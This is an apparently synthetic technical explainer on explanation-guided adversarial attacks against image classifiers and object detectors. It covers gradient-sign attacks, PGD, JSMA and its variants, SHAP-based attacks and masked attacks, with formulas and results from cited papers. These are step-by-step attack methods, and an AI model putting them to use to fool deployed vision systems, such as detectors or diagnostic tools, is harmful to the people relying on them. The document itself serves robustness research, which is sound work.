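# Using explanations to attack image classifiers and object detectors

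## What are adversarial perturbations and attribution maps, and how are they related?

An adversarial perturbation is a change, usually small, that an attacker makes to an input so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output. An attribution map, also called a saliency, relevance or importance map, scores each pixel or feature of an input by how much a given output of the model depends on it. Researchers developed perturbations to break image-recognition models and attribution maps to explain them, but the two share much of their mathematics. Many maps, and most of the best-known attacks, start from the derivative of the model's output with respect to its input. Explanation-guided attacks exploit this overlap by using an explanation of the model, typically an attribution map, to build the perturbation.

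### Classifiers, scores and gradients

An image classifier takes an image, stored as a list of numbers $x = (x_1, \ldots, x_N)$ with one entry for each colour channel of each pixel, and returns a score $S_c(x)$ for every class $c$, such as "dog" or "stop sign". The classifier predicts the class with the highest score. Most networks also pass the scores through the softmax function, $p_c = e^{S_c} / \sum_k e^{S_k}$, whose outputs are positive, add up to one and serve as probabilities.

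A loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how far the output of a model with weights $\theta$ is from the right answer $y$ on image $x$. The usual loss for classifiers is the cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model gives the right class. It is close to zero when $p_y$ is near one and grows without limit as $p_y$ falls towards zero.

The gradient of a function is the list of its partial derivatives, one per variable, each giving the rate at which the output changes when only that variable changes slightly. Engineers train a network by computing the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to the weights and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the loss. Backpropagation computes this gradient by applying the chain rule backwards through the layers. It can also compute the gradient with respect to the image $x$ while the weights stay fixed. This gradient, $\nabla_x L$,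 has one entry per pixel value and takes one forward and one backward pass through the network to compute.

### Gradient attacks

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that tiny changes to an image can fool neural networks because the networks behave in a nearly linear way. Adding a perturbation $\eta$ to an input $x$ changes a linear score $w \cdot x$ by $w \cdot \eta$. If no input value may change by more than $\epsilon$, the score rises most when every value moves by exactly $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign. The rise is then $\epsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of input values and $m$ is the average size of a weight, so it grows with $n$ even though the limit per value stays the same. For example, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so if $m$ is 0.001, changing each value by 0.007 in this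 way raises the score by about 1.05.

For a deep network, Goodfellow and colleagues put the gradient of the loss in the place of the weights:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

In the fast gradient sign method, the attacker computes one gradient, then brightens every pixel value whose derivative is positive and darkens every value whose derivative is negative, all by the same amount. Goodfellow and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with $\epsilon = 0.25$ on a scale from 0 to 1. A simple softmax classifier got 99.9% of the altered digits wrong, and a deeper network got 89.4% wrong with an average confidence of 97.6%. A quarter of the full range is a large change, but the digits are nearly pure black and white and people can still read them. For logistic regression, a linear model with two classes, the method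 gives the most damaging perturbation that the cap allows. It raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99% on the task of telling 3s from 7s. Random noise of the same size does much less damage because its effects on the score tend to cancel out.

The formula above is untargeted: any wrong answer will do. In a targeted attack the attacker wants one chosen wrong class $t$, and so moves downhill on the loss for that class, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) sets out:

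$$x' = x - \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, t))$$

A targeted attack is harder than an untargeted one under the same limits, because every successful targeted attack also succeeds as an untargeted attack, but not the reverse.

One step is quick but crude. Carlini and Wagner stress in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) that the sign method aims at speed and not at the smallest perturbation, and that many small steps do better than a single large one. The standard iterated form is projected gradient descent, or PGD:

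$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed perturbations and $\alpha$ is the step size. In each round, the attacker recomputes the gradient at the current image, takes a small signed step, and then applies the projection $\Pi$, which moves the image to the nearest point in the allowed set. If each pixel value may change by at most $\epsilon$, the projection clips each value to within $\epsilon$ of its original. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted this procedure from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients will do much better, which is one reason PGD became the usual standard of comparison for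 other attacks.

Defining the allowed set requires a measure of perturbation size, and the choice of measure affects which attacks count as good. The L0 size is the number of pixels changed. The L2 size is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared changes. The L-infinity size is the largest change to any single value. Changing one greyscale pixel by 0.5 gives an L0 size of 1 and L2 and L-infinity sizes of 0.5. Changing all 150,528 values of a colour image by 0.007 gives an L-infinity size of 0.007, an L2 size of about 2.7, and an L0 size equal to the number of pixels in the image. The limit on size is called the perturbation budget. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attacker reaches the goal within that budget, so it means little unless the budget is also reported.

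Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has to the model. With white-box access, the attacker can read the model's weights and compute its gradients, as both formulas above require. With query access, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, which may be scores for all classes (soft label) or just the top class (hard label). In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the perturbation on a surrogate model of their own and then uses it on the unseen target. Attacks with less access are usually weaker. Under their strongest white-box attacks, the networks that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist PGD were about 89% accurate on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Against transfer and other black-box attacks, the same networks kept more than 95% and 64% respectively.

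### Families of attribution method

An attribution method takes one output of a model, usually the score $S_c$ of one class, and gives every input feature $x_i$ a number $R_i$ for its contribution to that output. Methods differ in how they define this contribution.

The simplest attribution map uses the plain gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear class score, where the size of a pixel's weight is an obvious measure of its importance. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it close to any one image, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the class score, $\partial S_c / \partial x_i$. Their map takes the absolute value of each derivative and, for a colour image, the largest of the three channels. Computing it takes a single backward pass. They also pointed out that a large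 derivative marks a pixel where a very small change has a large effect on the class score. This nearly describes how to attack the network, though they used the map to locate objects in photographs. Gradient maps tend to look noisy. SmoothGrad, a common remedy, averages the maps of several copies of the image with random noise added to each.

Gradient times input multiplies the derivative of the class score with respect to each feature by the feature's value, $x_i \cdot \partial S_c / \partial x_i$. The method was introduced to make attribution maps sharper, but the multiplication also changes what each value means, from the score's rate of change to an amount of the score attributed to that feature.

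Both methods fail on a saturated input, one so far past a threshold that small changes no longer register. Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Explainability*, give the function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU returns its argument if positive and zero otherwise. At $x = 2$ the output is 1 and the derivative is 0, so the plain gradient and gradient times input both score the feature at zero, even though the output would fall to 0 if $x$ did. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan dealt with this in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) by integrated gradients, which averages the derivative along a straight line from a baseline $\bar{x}$, often a black image, to the actual input:

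$$R_i = (x_i - \bar{x}_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}\big(\bar{x} + \alpha(x - \bar{x})\big) \, d\alpha$$

In the saturated example, with a baseline of 0, the derivative is 1 over half of the line and 0 over the rest, so the attribution is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, exactly the difference in output. Integrated gradients always add up to the score at the input minus the score at the baseline, a property called completeness. The method requires choosing a baseline and takes some 50 to 200 gradient computations instead of one. Several sets of axioms have been proved to be satisfied only by integrated gradients, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each of those proofs fixes the class of methods and the path in advance, so the result still depends on assumptions.

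Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the class score at the output and hands it back through the network one layer at a time. Each neuron $k$ divides its relevance $r_k$ among the neurons $j$ that feed it, in proportion to what each supplied:

$$r_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\epsilon + \sum_{j'} a_{j'} w_{j'k}} \, r_k$$

where $a_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$, $w_{jk}$ the weight between the two neurons, and $\epsilon$ a small number that prevents division by zero. It looks quite unlike a gradient. Yet Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, proved that in a network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs this rule yields the same map as gradient times input. An attacker who swaps one of these two methods for the other on such a network gains nothing.

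*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju et al., 2016) introduced a method that uses gradients at the last convolutional layer of an image network rather than at the pixels. This layer holds a stack of small grids, called feature maps, each of which responds to some visual pattern at each location. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over each map, uses these averages as weights to sum the maps, sets negative values to zero and enlarges the result to the size of the image. The result highlights a coarse region of the image, and the weights also rank the network's internal features for that class.

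Other methods don't use gradients. Zeiler and Fergus's *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes the occlusion map, which is made by covering part of the image with a grey patch, running the classifier again, recording how far the score drops, and repeating this across the image. The version for single features is $R_i = S_c(x) - S_c(x \text{ with } x_i = 0)$. Occlusion is slow, and Ancona and colleagues show that the size of the patch strongly affects the resulting map. But it requires only inputs and outputs, so an attacker who can query the classifier for scores can compute it.

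Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) summarises a feature's Shapley value as its average marginal contribution to the model's output over all possible subsets of the other features. Suppose a model outputs 1 when two features are both present and 0 otherwise. Removing either feature drops the output by 1, so occlusion scores each at 1, for a total of 2. Shapley values split the output between them, giving each one half. An exact calculation requires all $2^N$ subsets of $N$ features, so in practice people use SHAP, a family of algorithms that estimate the values.

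### One gradient, two uses

The attack formula uses the gradient of the loss, and the gradient map uses the gradient of a class score. For the cross-entropy loss the chain rule connects them in one line:

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_k p_k \nabla_x S_k - \nabla_x S_y$$

The attack direction is thus a weighted sum of the gradients behind the maps of all the classes, minus the gradient for the true class. When there are only two classes, $y$ and $o$, the right-hand side reduces to $p_o(\nabla_x S_o - \nabla_x S_y)$. This is the gradient of the margin $S_o - S_y$ multiplied by $p_o$, a positive factor that the sign function removes. The gradient used to draw the map for that margin is therefore enough to compute the attack.

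The gradient map keeps only the size of each derivative, while the fast gradient sign method keeps only its sign. Whether the size matters to an attacker depends on how the perturbation is limited. Suppose the attacker wants to raise the loss as far as possible and treats the model as linear near the image. Under an L-infinity limit of $\epsilon$, the best perturbation shifts every pixel value by the full $\epsilon$ regardless of the size of its derivative, so ranking the pixels doesn't help. Under an L2 limit, the best change to each value is proportional to its derivative. If the attacker may alter only $k$ pixel values, each by the same amount, the best choice is the $k$ values with the largest absolute derivatives, which are the brightest points of the gradient map. A map of where the model is sensitive is therefore most useful when the attacker can change only part of the image.

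Which kind of map to use is a separate matter, and three features are enough to show it. Let a model compute

$$\text{score} = 3a - b + 0.2c + 0.1$$

and let a negative score flip the predicted class. At $(a, b, c) = (0.1, 1, 5)$ the score is $0.3 - 1 + 1 + 0.1 = 0.4$. The attacker wants it below zero.

| Feature | Value | Gradient | Gradient × input | Score after a 0.2 change against the class | Score after setting it to zero |
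|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 | −0.2 (flips) | 0.1 |
| b | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| c | 5 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.36 | −0.6 (flips) |

Feature $a$ matters most and $c$ hardly matters when measured by the gradient, but $c$ matters much more than $a$ when measured by gradient times input. Both columns are correct because they describe different changes. The effect of a small change depends on the slope, so lowering $a$ by 0.2 flips the class, while lowering $c$ by 0.2 does not. Deleting a feature removes its whole contribution, so setting $c$ to zero flips the class, while setting $a$ to zero does not because $a$ contributed little. Feature $b$ counts against the class, so deleting it only raises the score.

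Sensitivity maps, such as the plain gradient, therefore suit small changes, and contribution maps, such as gradient times input, suit deletions. In this linear case, integrated gradients, occlusion and Shapley values give the same contributions as gradient times input when their baseline is zero. The example also shows the effect of the budget. If all three features may move by $\epsilon$, the score falls by $4.2\epsilon$, and the class flips once $\epsilon$ passes about 0.095. An attacker who may change only one feature has to move $a$ by more than 0.133, or $c$ by more than 2.

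Ancona and colleagues make the same distinction between sensitivity and contribution, which they call "local" and "global" attribution. In their example, one investment returns 1.05 times its value and another returns ten times. If someone puts 100,000 dollars in the first and 1,000 in the second, an extra dollar would add more to the total in the second, but the first produces 105,000 of the final 115,000 dollars. They give adversarial perturbation as a practical use of sensitivity attributions, and say that people usually want an explanation to show contributions. If they are right, the maps that companies and researchers most often show to users are not the ones best matched to small perturbations.

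Deleting a feature means replacing it with another value, and the effect depends on that value. Replacing $c$ with 4 instead of zero lowers the score only to 0.2, which isn't enough to flip the decision. Similarly, a contribution map with a black baseline is a guide to which pixels to black out, but it may be a poor guide to which pixels to cover with grey. The number of deletions also matters. Ancona and colleagues tested this on a network that reads handwritten digits by blanking out pixels in the order of their attribution scores. The occlusion ranking reduced the target output more at first, but after about 20 pixels the integrated gradients ranking reduced it more, probably because occlusion tests pixels one at a time and misses groups that can substitute for each other. They also proved that none of the methods they compared can predict the effect of removing every possible set of features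 unless the model behaves linearly.

In a deep network, the gradient changes as the image changes. Mądry and colleagues observed that larger perturbations correlate less well with the gradient at the original image, and that some successful perturbations are even negatively correlated with it. PGD therefore computes a new gradient at each step. If an attacker instead computes one map from the clean image and uses it throughout, the map becomes less reliable as the attack proceeds. A saturated feature is an extreme case because its gradient is zero, which is correct for a small change but badly misleading for a large one. This all assumes that the map reflects what the model uses, a property known as faithfulness, which is open to doubt for several popular methods.

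### Object detectors

A classifier gives one answer per image, while an object detector has to locate and name every object of interest. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, describe the output for each object as a class label and a rectangular bounding box, defined by two position coordinates, a height and a width. Many detectors also give a confidence score for every class and an objectness score, which is the estimated probability that the box contains any object. The training loss is the sum of three terms, one each for the class, objectness, and the box's position and shape.

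A typical object detector first produces many overlapping candidate boxes, or raw predictions. One-stage detectors such as YOLO and SSD compute boxes and classes directly. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions that may contain an object, then refine and classify them. Both types may produce dozens of candidates for a single car, so the detector must filter them before giving its final output.

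The usual measure of overlap between two boxes is intersection over union (IoU), the area they share divided by the area they cover together. Two boxes of 10 by 10 pixels, one 2 pixels to the right of the other, share 80 pixels and cover 120, so their IoU is 0.67. For each class, non-maximum suppression keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box whose IoU with it exceeds a threshold, and repeats with the remaining boxes. Some newer transformer-based detectors, such as DETR, learn to produce one box per object and skip this step.

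Suppression makes a detector harder to attack. Suppose two candidate boxes for the same car score 0.9 and 0.8. Suppression normally deletes the weaker one, but if an attacker lowers the 0.9 score to 0.1, the 0.8 box survives and the detector still reports the car. To remove an object, the attacker has to change the raw predictions behind it, not only the box that a user sees. Detectors are also harder to explain, because an attribution map explains a single number and a detector outputs several for each of many boxes.

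Researchers grade detectors by mean average precision, or mAP. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are right, and a box counts as right if its class is correct and its IoU with the true box reaches a set threshold. Average precision summarises precision as the detector reports more boxes, from the most confident to the least. mAP is the mean of these values over classes, IoU thresholds, or both; Nguyen and colleagues warn that definitions vary between papers. Researchers commonly measure an attack's strength by how much it lowers mAP, but this does not distinguish between kinds of error. An attack that makes the detector label every truck as a bus may lower mAP as much as one that causes random errors.

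Those kinds of error correspond to three goals. The attacker may remove an object ("vanishing"), for instance by lowering the objectness scores of its candidate boxes. They may relabel it ("miscategorisation") by raising the score of a wrong class above that of the right one, or invent an object ("fabrication") by raising objectness where nothing is present. Nguyen and colleagues tabulate 23 attack methods by the part of the detector each targets. Most target the class scores and only one targets a relevance map, so attacks on detectors have rarely used explanations so far.

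### Attacks that use explanations and attacks on explanations

Papers that mention both explanations and attacks often have different aims. Pachl, Langer and colleagues, in *A View on Vulnerabilites*, reviewed more than 70 publications up to March 2024 and sorted them into two groups. Attacks on XAI (explainable AI) try to change the explanation. XAI-enhanced attacks use an explanation to make the model's predictions wrong or to breach privacy, for example by copying the model or working out whose data trained it. Explanation-guided attacks, meaning those on predictions, belong to the XAI-enhanced group. The survey found ten such studies on images. According to the survey, the attacker uses a map to find important pixels or features and perturbs only those, which keeps the success rate high with fewer changes.

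To attack an explanation, the attacker looks for an input $x'$ similar to $x$ that keeps the prediction nearly the same, $f(x') \approx f(x)$, but visibly changes the explanation $g(f, x')$, where $f$ is the model and $g(f, x)$ is the explanation of its output on $x$. Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, credit Ghorbani and colleagues with the first such attack. Its update rule is nearly the same as the iterated sign attack's, but it uses the change in the map in place of the loss and requires the predicted class to stay the same. The attack misleads the person who reads the map. Pachl and colleagues give the example of a scan where the diagnosis is unchanged but the highlighted region has moved, so a radiologist takes the biopsy from the wrong place.

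Attacks are better classified by their aim than by their tools, as a recent example shows. Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *EXIAA*, take an image that a classifier labels, say, "dog" and find the class with the second-highest probability, say "cat". They pick the cat image on which the classifier is most confident, compute its attribution map, and select the pixel values with the highest positive scores. They then blend those values into the dog image at the same positions, with a weight between 0.03 and 0.15. The attack takes one step and needs only predictions and explanations, not access to the model's weights. On two ImageNet classifiers, it changed the attribution maps considerably more than Gaussian noise at the same setting did, though noise is an easy baseline to beat. The effect was larger on the transformer than on the convolutional network. Although the method uses an explanation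 to build the perturbation, it is an attack on explanations because it aims to change the dog image's attribution map while keeping its label.

Some attacks pursue both aims together. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, had in mind a human reviewer who checks the attribution map for signs of tampering, since an ordinary adversarial image often produces an odd-looking one. Their attack minimises a sum of two terms within an L-infinity budget:

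$$\ell_{\text{prd}}(f(x), c_t) + \lambda \, \ell_{\text{int}}(g(x; f), m_t)$$

The first term is small when the classifier outputs the attacker's chosen class $c_t$, the second is small when the map resembles a chosen map $m_t$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. If $m_t$ is the map of the clean image, the attack changes the prediction but keeps the explanation similar. Pachl and colleagues formally define XAI-enhanced attacks on predictions in this way, as a wrong prediction with a similar explanation. Their definition is narrower than most of the practice they describe, because an attacker who uses a map only to choose which pixels to change need not care what the map looks like afterwards.

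## How does an attribution map choose which pixels of an image to change?

An attacker who may change only part of an image can use an attribution map's ranking of the pixels to choose which part. Some attacks change the top-ranked pixels a few at a time until the prediction flips. Others use the map to select a region and run an ordinary gradient attack inside it. Most of these attacks assume white-box access, where a map computed from the model's gradients gives the attacker no new information because the attacker could already compute those gradients. The map only provides a rule for allocating the perturbation budget, and this rule is useful only if it works better than other ways of allocating the same budget.

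### The Jacobian-based saliency map attack

Simonyan and colleagues used gradient maps to see which pixels a network responds to. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, used the same kind of derivative to pick pixels to change. Their method, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), is targeted: the attacker chooses a wrong class $t$ and tries to reach it by changing as few pixels as possible. The Jacobian is the table of all the first derivatives $\partial S_j / \partial x_i$, one for every class $j$ and pixel $i$. A gradient map for one class uses only that class's derivatives. JSMA uses all of them, because a pixel that raises the target's score is of little use if it raises the other classes' scores as well. The map gives pixel $i$ the value

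$$R_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \dfrac{\partial S_t}{\partial x_i} < 0 \ \text{ or } \ \sum_{j \neq t} \dfrac{\partial S_j}{\partial x_i} > 0 \\[2ex] \dfrac{\partial S_t}{\partial x_i} \left| \sum_{j \neq t} \dfrac{\partial S_j}{\partial x_i} \right| & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The first line rejects any pixel where brightening would lower the target's score or raise the combined score of the other classes. The second line ranks the remaining pixels by the product of the two effects. The same formula with the inequalities reversed finds pixels to darken.

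Papernot and colleagues define the map on the network's output probabilities, but in practice they compute it from the ten values just before the softmax, where the derivatives are less extreme. If the map used probabilities, which add up to one, the other classes together would lose exactly what the target gains. The two factors in the formula would always be equal in size, and the map would reduce to the square of one derivative. The values before the softmax can change independently, so the second factor adds information.

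Few single pixels pass both tests. According to *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack* (2018), the condition on the other classes often rules a pixel out. JSMA therefore searches over pairs of pixels, adding their derivatives before applying the tests. In an example from Papernot and colleagues, one pixel has a derivative of 5 for the target and 0.1 for the other classes combined, so it fails the second test. Another has −0.5 for the target and −6 for the others, so it fails the first. Their sums, 4.5 and −5.9, pass both tests and give the pair a value of 4.5 × 5.9 = 26.55.

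The attack is a greedy loop. In each round, the attacker computes the Jacobian at the current image, finds the pair of pixels with the highest attribution value, sets both to full brightness and removes them from the search. The loop ends when the network outputs the target class or the budget runs out. The attacker never reverses an earlier choice, even if a later one makes it unnecessary.

Papernot and colleagues tested the loop on LeNet, a small convolutional network, with 30,000 digits from MNIST. They tried to make the network classify each digit as each of the nine others, a total of 270,000 attempts, and allowed changes to at most 14.5% of the pixels. The attack succeeded 97.10% of the time. Successful attempts changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or 32 of 784, and each image took less than a second. Darkening pixels instead of brightening them worked only 64.7% of the time. The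 digits 1 and 7 were the hardest to produce, perhaps because brightening only adds ink and those digits have the least ink.

A change with a small L0 size can still be visible, since each chosen pixel may go from black to white. In an online study, people correctly named 95.3% of the clean digits, about 90% of the digits when the attack had changed fewer than 14.29% of the pixels, and 71% above that level. People could still read most of the altered digits, but they were not asked whether they noticed the changes.

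JSMA requires white-box access to the architecture and weights, though not to the training data. Its main drawback is the time it takes to search pairs of pixels. An MNIST digit has 306,936 pairs of pixels, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 11 billion pairs of pixel values. *Adversarial-Playground* (2017), which describes a web tool for demonstrating attacks, reports that JSMA could take more than two-thirds of a second per example. The paper's faster variant pairs every pixel only with a short list of top-ranked ones, which can halve the time at a similar success rate.

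Another weakness is that JSMA's sum over the other classes counts them all equally, so a pixel can rank highly because it lowers the score of a class that was never likely to win. *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks* (2020) introduced versions that address this, including one that weights each class by its current probability. In targeted tests on more than 790,000 images, the new versions were faster and more efficient than JSMA. They still did not match Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack at finding a small set of pixels to change, though they were more than 50 times as fast on CIFAR-10. The L0 attack starts with a perturbation of the whole image and removes pixels from it step by step.

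### FastJSMA

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *FastJSMA*, replaced the full Jacobian with two gradients and dropped the search over pairs. To obtain each gradient, the attacker writes down an artificial output $v$ and differentiates the loss between the network's real output $f(x)$ and $v$. One artificial output lowers the current class $y$ by 1 and raises every other class by 1. The other only lowers the current class. If the loss is the squared error $\frac{1}{2}\lVert f(x) - v \rVert^2$, for instance, the two gradients are

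$$g^+ = \nabla f_y - \sum_{j \neq y} \nabla f_j \qquad \text{and} \qquad g^- = \nabla f_y$$

A single backward pass computes the sum in $g^+$, so the attacker does not need a separate pass for each class. FastJSMA rescales the two gradients to the same average size, multiplies $g^-$ by the number of classes $N$, and adds the two together. It then discards the pixels below a threshold and changes the top-ranked ones. To find an easy direction, the attacker repeats this for several of the most likely wrong classes (about $\sqrt{N}$ on large datasets), each time adding a boost for that class to $g^-$. The attacker stops at the first success.

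Gao and colleagues compared the attacks on ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, using CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar images in 100 classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). Each attack could change 8 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR image (0.78%) or 196 of the 50,176 pixels in an ImageNet image (0.39%, though the paper reports 0.78% for both).

| Attack | CIFAR-10 success | Time per image (µs) | CIFAR-100 success | Time per image (µs) | ImageNet success | Time per image (µs) |
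|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 7.55% | 3 | 15.31% | 3 | 2.97% | 8 |
| JSMA | 43.79% | 11,769 | 43.87% | 61,166 | out of memory | – |
| Weighted JSMA | 51.56% | 8,641 | 49.78% | 51,065 | out of memory | – |
| FastJSMA | 43.98% | 339 | 45.30% | 751 | 54.89% | 7,908 |

FastJSMA matched JSMA's success rate and was about 35 times faster on CIFAR-10 and 81 times faster on CIFAR-100. The weighted version of JSMA remained the most successful on both datasets. FastJSMA also ran on ImageNet, where the older attacks needed more than the graphics card's 24 gigabytes of memory. The paper describes the new ranking as mathematically equivalent to the old one, but it is an approximation because it ignores pairs and adds effects that JSMA multiplies. Both gradients contributed on CIFAR-10, where $g^-$ alone succeeded on 35.75% of images and $g^+$ alone on 30.66%.

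These rates can't be fairly compared with the 97% of 2015 because the experiments differ too much. All the attacks in the table are untargeted, which is easier, but they were tested on different networks and images and may change only a much smaller share of the pixels. With 50 pixels instead of 8, FastJSMA's success rate on CIFAR-10 rose to 69.5%. Like JSMA, it requires white-box access.

### Attacks that use SHAP values

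JSMA ranks pixels by their derivatives but may then move them across the full range of brightness, and contribution maps should suit such large changes better. Mollard, Becker and Röhrbein (2026), in *Adversarial Evasion Attacks on Computer Vision using SHAP Values*, built an attack on contributions. They had plotted the SHAP values of many pixels against the pixels' brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, and found a butterfly shape. Very dark and very bright pixels could have a large influence in either direction, while those near the middle, at around 0.4 for photographs of animals and 0.3 or lower for MNIST, had almost none. Moving a pixel towards the middle should therefore cancel its influence. The attack has four steps:

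1. Compute the SHAP value $\phi_i$ of every pixel value for the class under attack.
2. Keep the pixel values with a strong influence, $|\phi_i| \geq v$. The suggested threshold is twice the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the SHAP values.
3. Of these, keep only the very bright ($x_i \geq 1 - h$) and the very dark ($x_i \leq h$), with $h$ between 0.2 and 0.3.
4. Lower the bright values and raise the dark ones by $\epsilon |\phi_i|$.

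The suggested starting strength is $\epsilon = 1/(20\sigma)$, which moves a value at the threshold by 0.1 and one with twice the influence by 0.2.

The description of the attack doesn't match its formula on one point. Mollard and colleagues argue that cancelling the evidence for a class is not enough, because neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information. They say the attack should also strengthen pixels that count against the class by pushing them outwards, towards 0 or 1. But the formula, which the steps above follow, uses only the size of the SHAP value and not its sign, so it moves both kinds of pixel towards the middle and weakens the evidence against the class too. It isn't clear which rule produced the results.

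Mollard and colleagues compared their attack with a version of the gradient-sign attack on four datasets. They used small convolutional networks for three of them and EfficientNetB7, which has more than 66 million parameters, for the fourth.

| Dataset | Parameters in the network | Accuracy without attack | Misclassified, gradient-sign attack | Misclassified, SHAP attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal Faces | 76,000 | 99.5% | 52% ($\epsilon$ = 0.2) | 73% ($\epsilon$ = 50) |
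| Woman and Man Faces | 76,000 | 97% | 69% ($\epsilon$ = 0.2) | 98% ($\epsilon$ = 60) |
| MNIST | 450,000 | 99% | 34% ($\epsilon$ = 0.2) | 60% ($\epsilon$ = 1.5) |
| Cats and Dogs | over 66 million | 98% | 98% ($\epsilon$ = 0.01) | 89% ($\epsilon$ = 80) |

The SHAP attack did better on three datasets and worse on the one with the large network. The comparison is weak evidence either way, because the researchers matched the strengths of the two attacks by eye instead of measuring the size of the changes. The two values of $\epsilon$ can't be compared directly, since one caps the change to a pixel and the other multiplies a SHAP value.

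The gradient-sign attack may also have failed for a reason that has little to do with explanations. Mollard and colleagues found that it sometimes made the network more confident in the right class, which they attribute to uninformative gradients. When a network is very confident, the gradient of the loss can be so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and the sign function then gives no direction for changing the pixels. An attacker can avoid this by differentiating the scores before the softmax instead, a simple remedy that the study did not test.

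Mollard and colleagues present the SHAP attack as white-box. It also needs images for estimating the SHAP values, and the estimates take a lot of computing power when the images are large.

*MISLEAD* (Khazanchi, Govindarajulu and colleagues, 2024) uses SHAP to attack models of tabular data, where each input is a row of named features such as age or income. It estimates SHAP values using only query access to the model. It labels each feature value low, medium or high and counts how often each label goes with a positive or negative SHAP value for each class. It uses these counts to build a table of which way to move each feature to get from one class to another, and a binary search then looks for the smallest change that works. The researchers tested the attack on a support vector machine, a classic type of classifier, using Iris, a dataset of flowers with four features and three classes. With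 a limit of 0.3 on features scaled from 0 to 1, the untargeted attack succeeded on 86% of samples, against 68% for PGD and 48% for a one-step gradient attack. Such a large gap is surprising because the gradient attacks have more access to the model, so they may have been badly tuned for it. The result is weak evidence about images with thousands of pixels, because a change of 0.3 is nearly a third of a feature's range and the attack had only four features to choose from.

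### Gradient attacks behind a mask

A map can also limit which pixels an attack may change, while an ordinary gradient method computes the changes. *Gradient Shielding* (Gu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) took this approach with image classifiers. *Focused Adversarial Attacks* (Cilloni, Walter and Fleming, 2022) describes two versions of the method. In the interactive version, the attacker selects the region by hand. The automatic version finds the sensitive regions beforehand and sets the gradient to zero everywhere else, so the pixels there do not change. Both versions require white-box access to compute the gradient, but selecting a region by hand does not require an explanation of the model.

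Hu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *DDSA*, measured what happens as the mask shrinks. DDSA stands for Dual-Domain Strategic Attack, a method for testing the robustness of systems that process long streams of images, such as those from search-and-rescue drones. The tester computes an integrated-gradients map with a blank image as the baseline, and builds a mask $B$ that is 1 where the map reaches a threshold and 0 elsewhere. The one-step attack becomes

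$$x' = x + \epsilon \, B \odot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two grids pixel by pixel. Hu and colleagues ran this attack and several lengths of PGD on ResNet-18 classifiers, one for CIFAR-10 and one for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. The table gives the success rate when the mask lets through each share of the pixels.

| Attack | 100% | 90% | 80% | 60% | 40% |
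|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one step | 84.36% | 84.01% | 83.21% | 80.88% | 76.06% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD with 10 steps | 98.77% | 98.63% | 98.29% | 96.82% | 93.96% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD with 60 steps | 99.87% | 99.86% | 99.77% | 99.51% | 98.64% |
| Fashion-MNIST, one step | 78.52% | 78.42% | 78.36% | 78.14% | 76.25% |
| Fashion-MNIST, PGD with 10 steps | 86.93% | 86.11% | 85.42% | 83.53% | 81.36% |
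| Fashion-MNIST, PGD with 60 steps | 89.11% | 88.50% | 87.88% | 85.89% | 83.11% |

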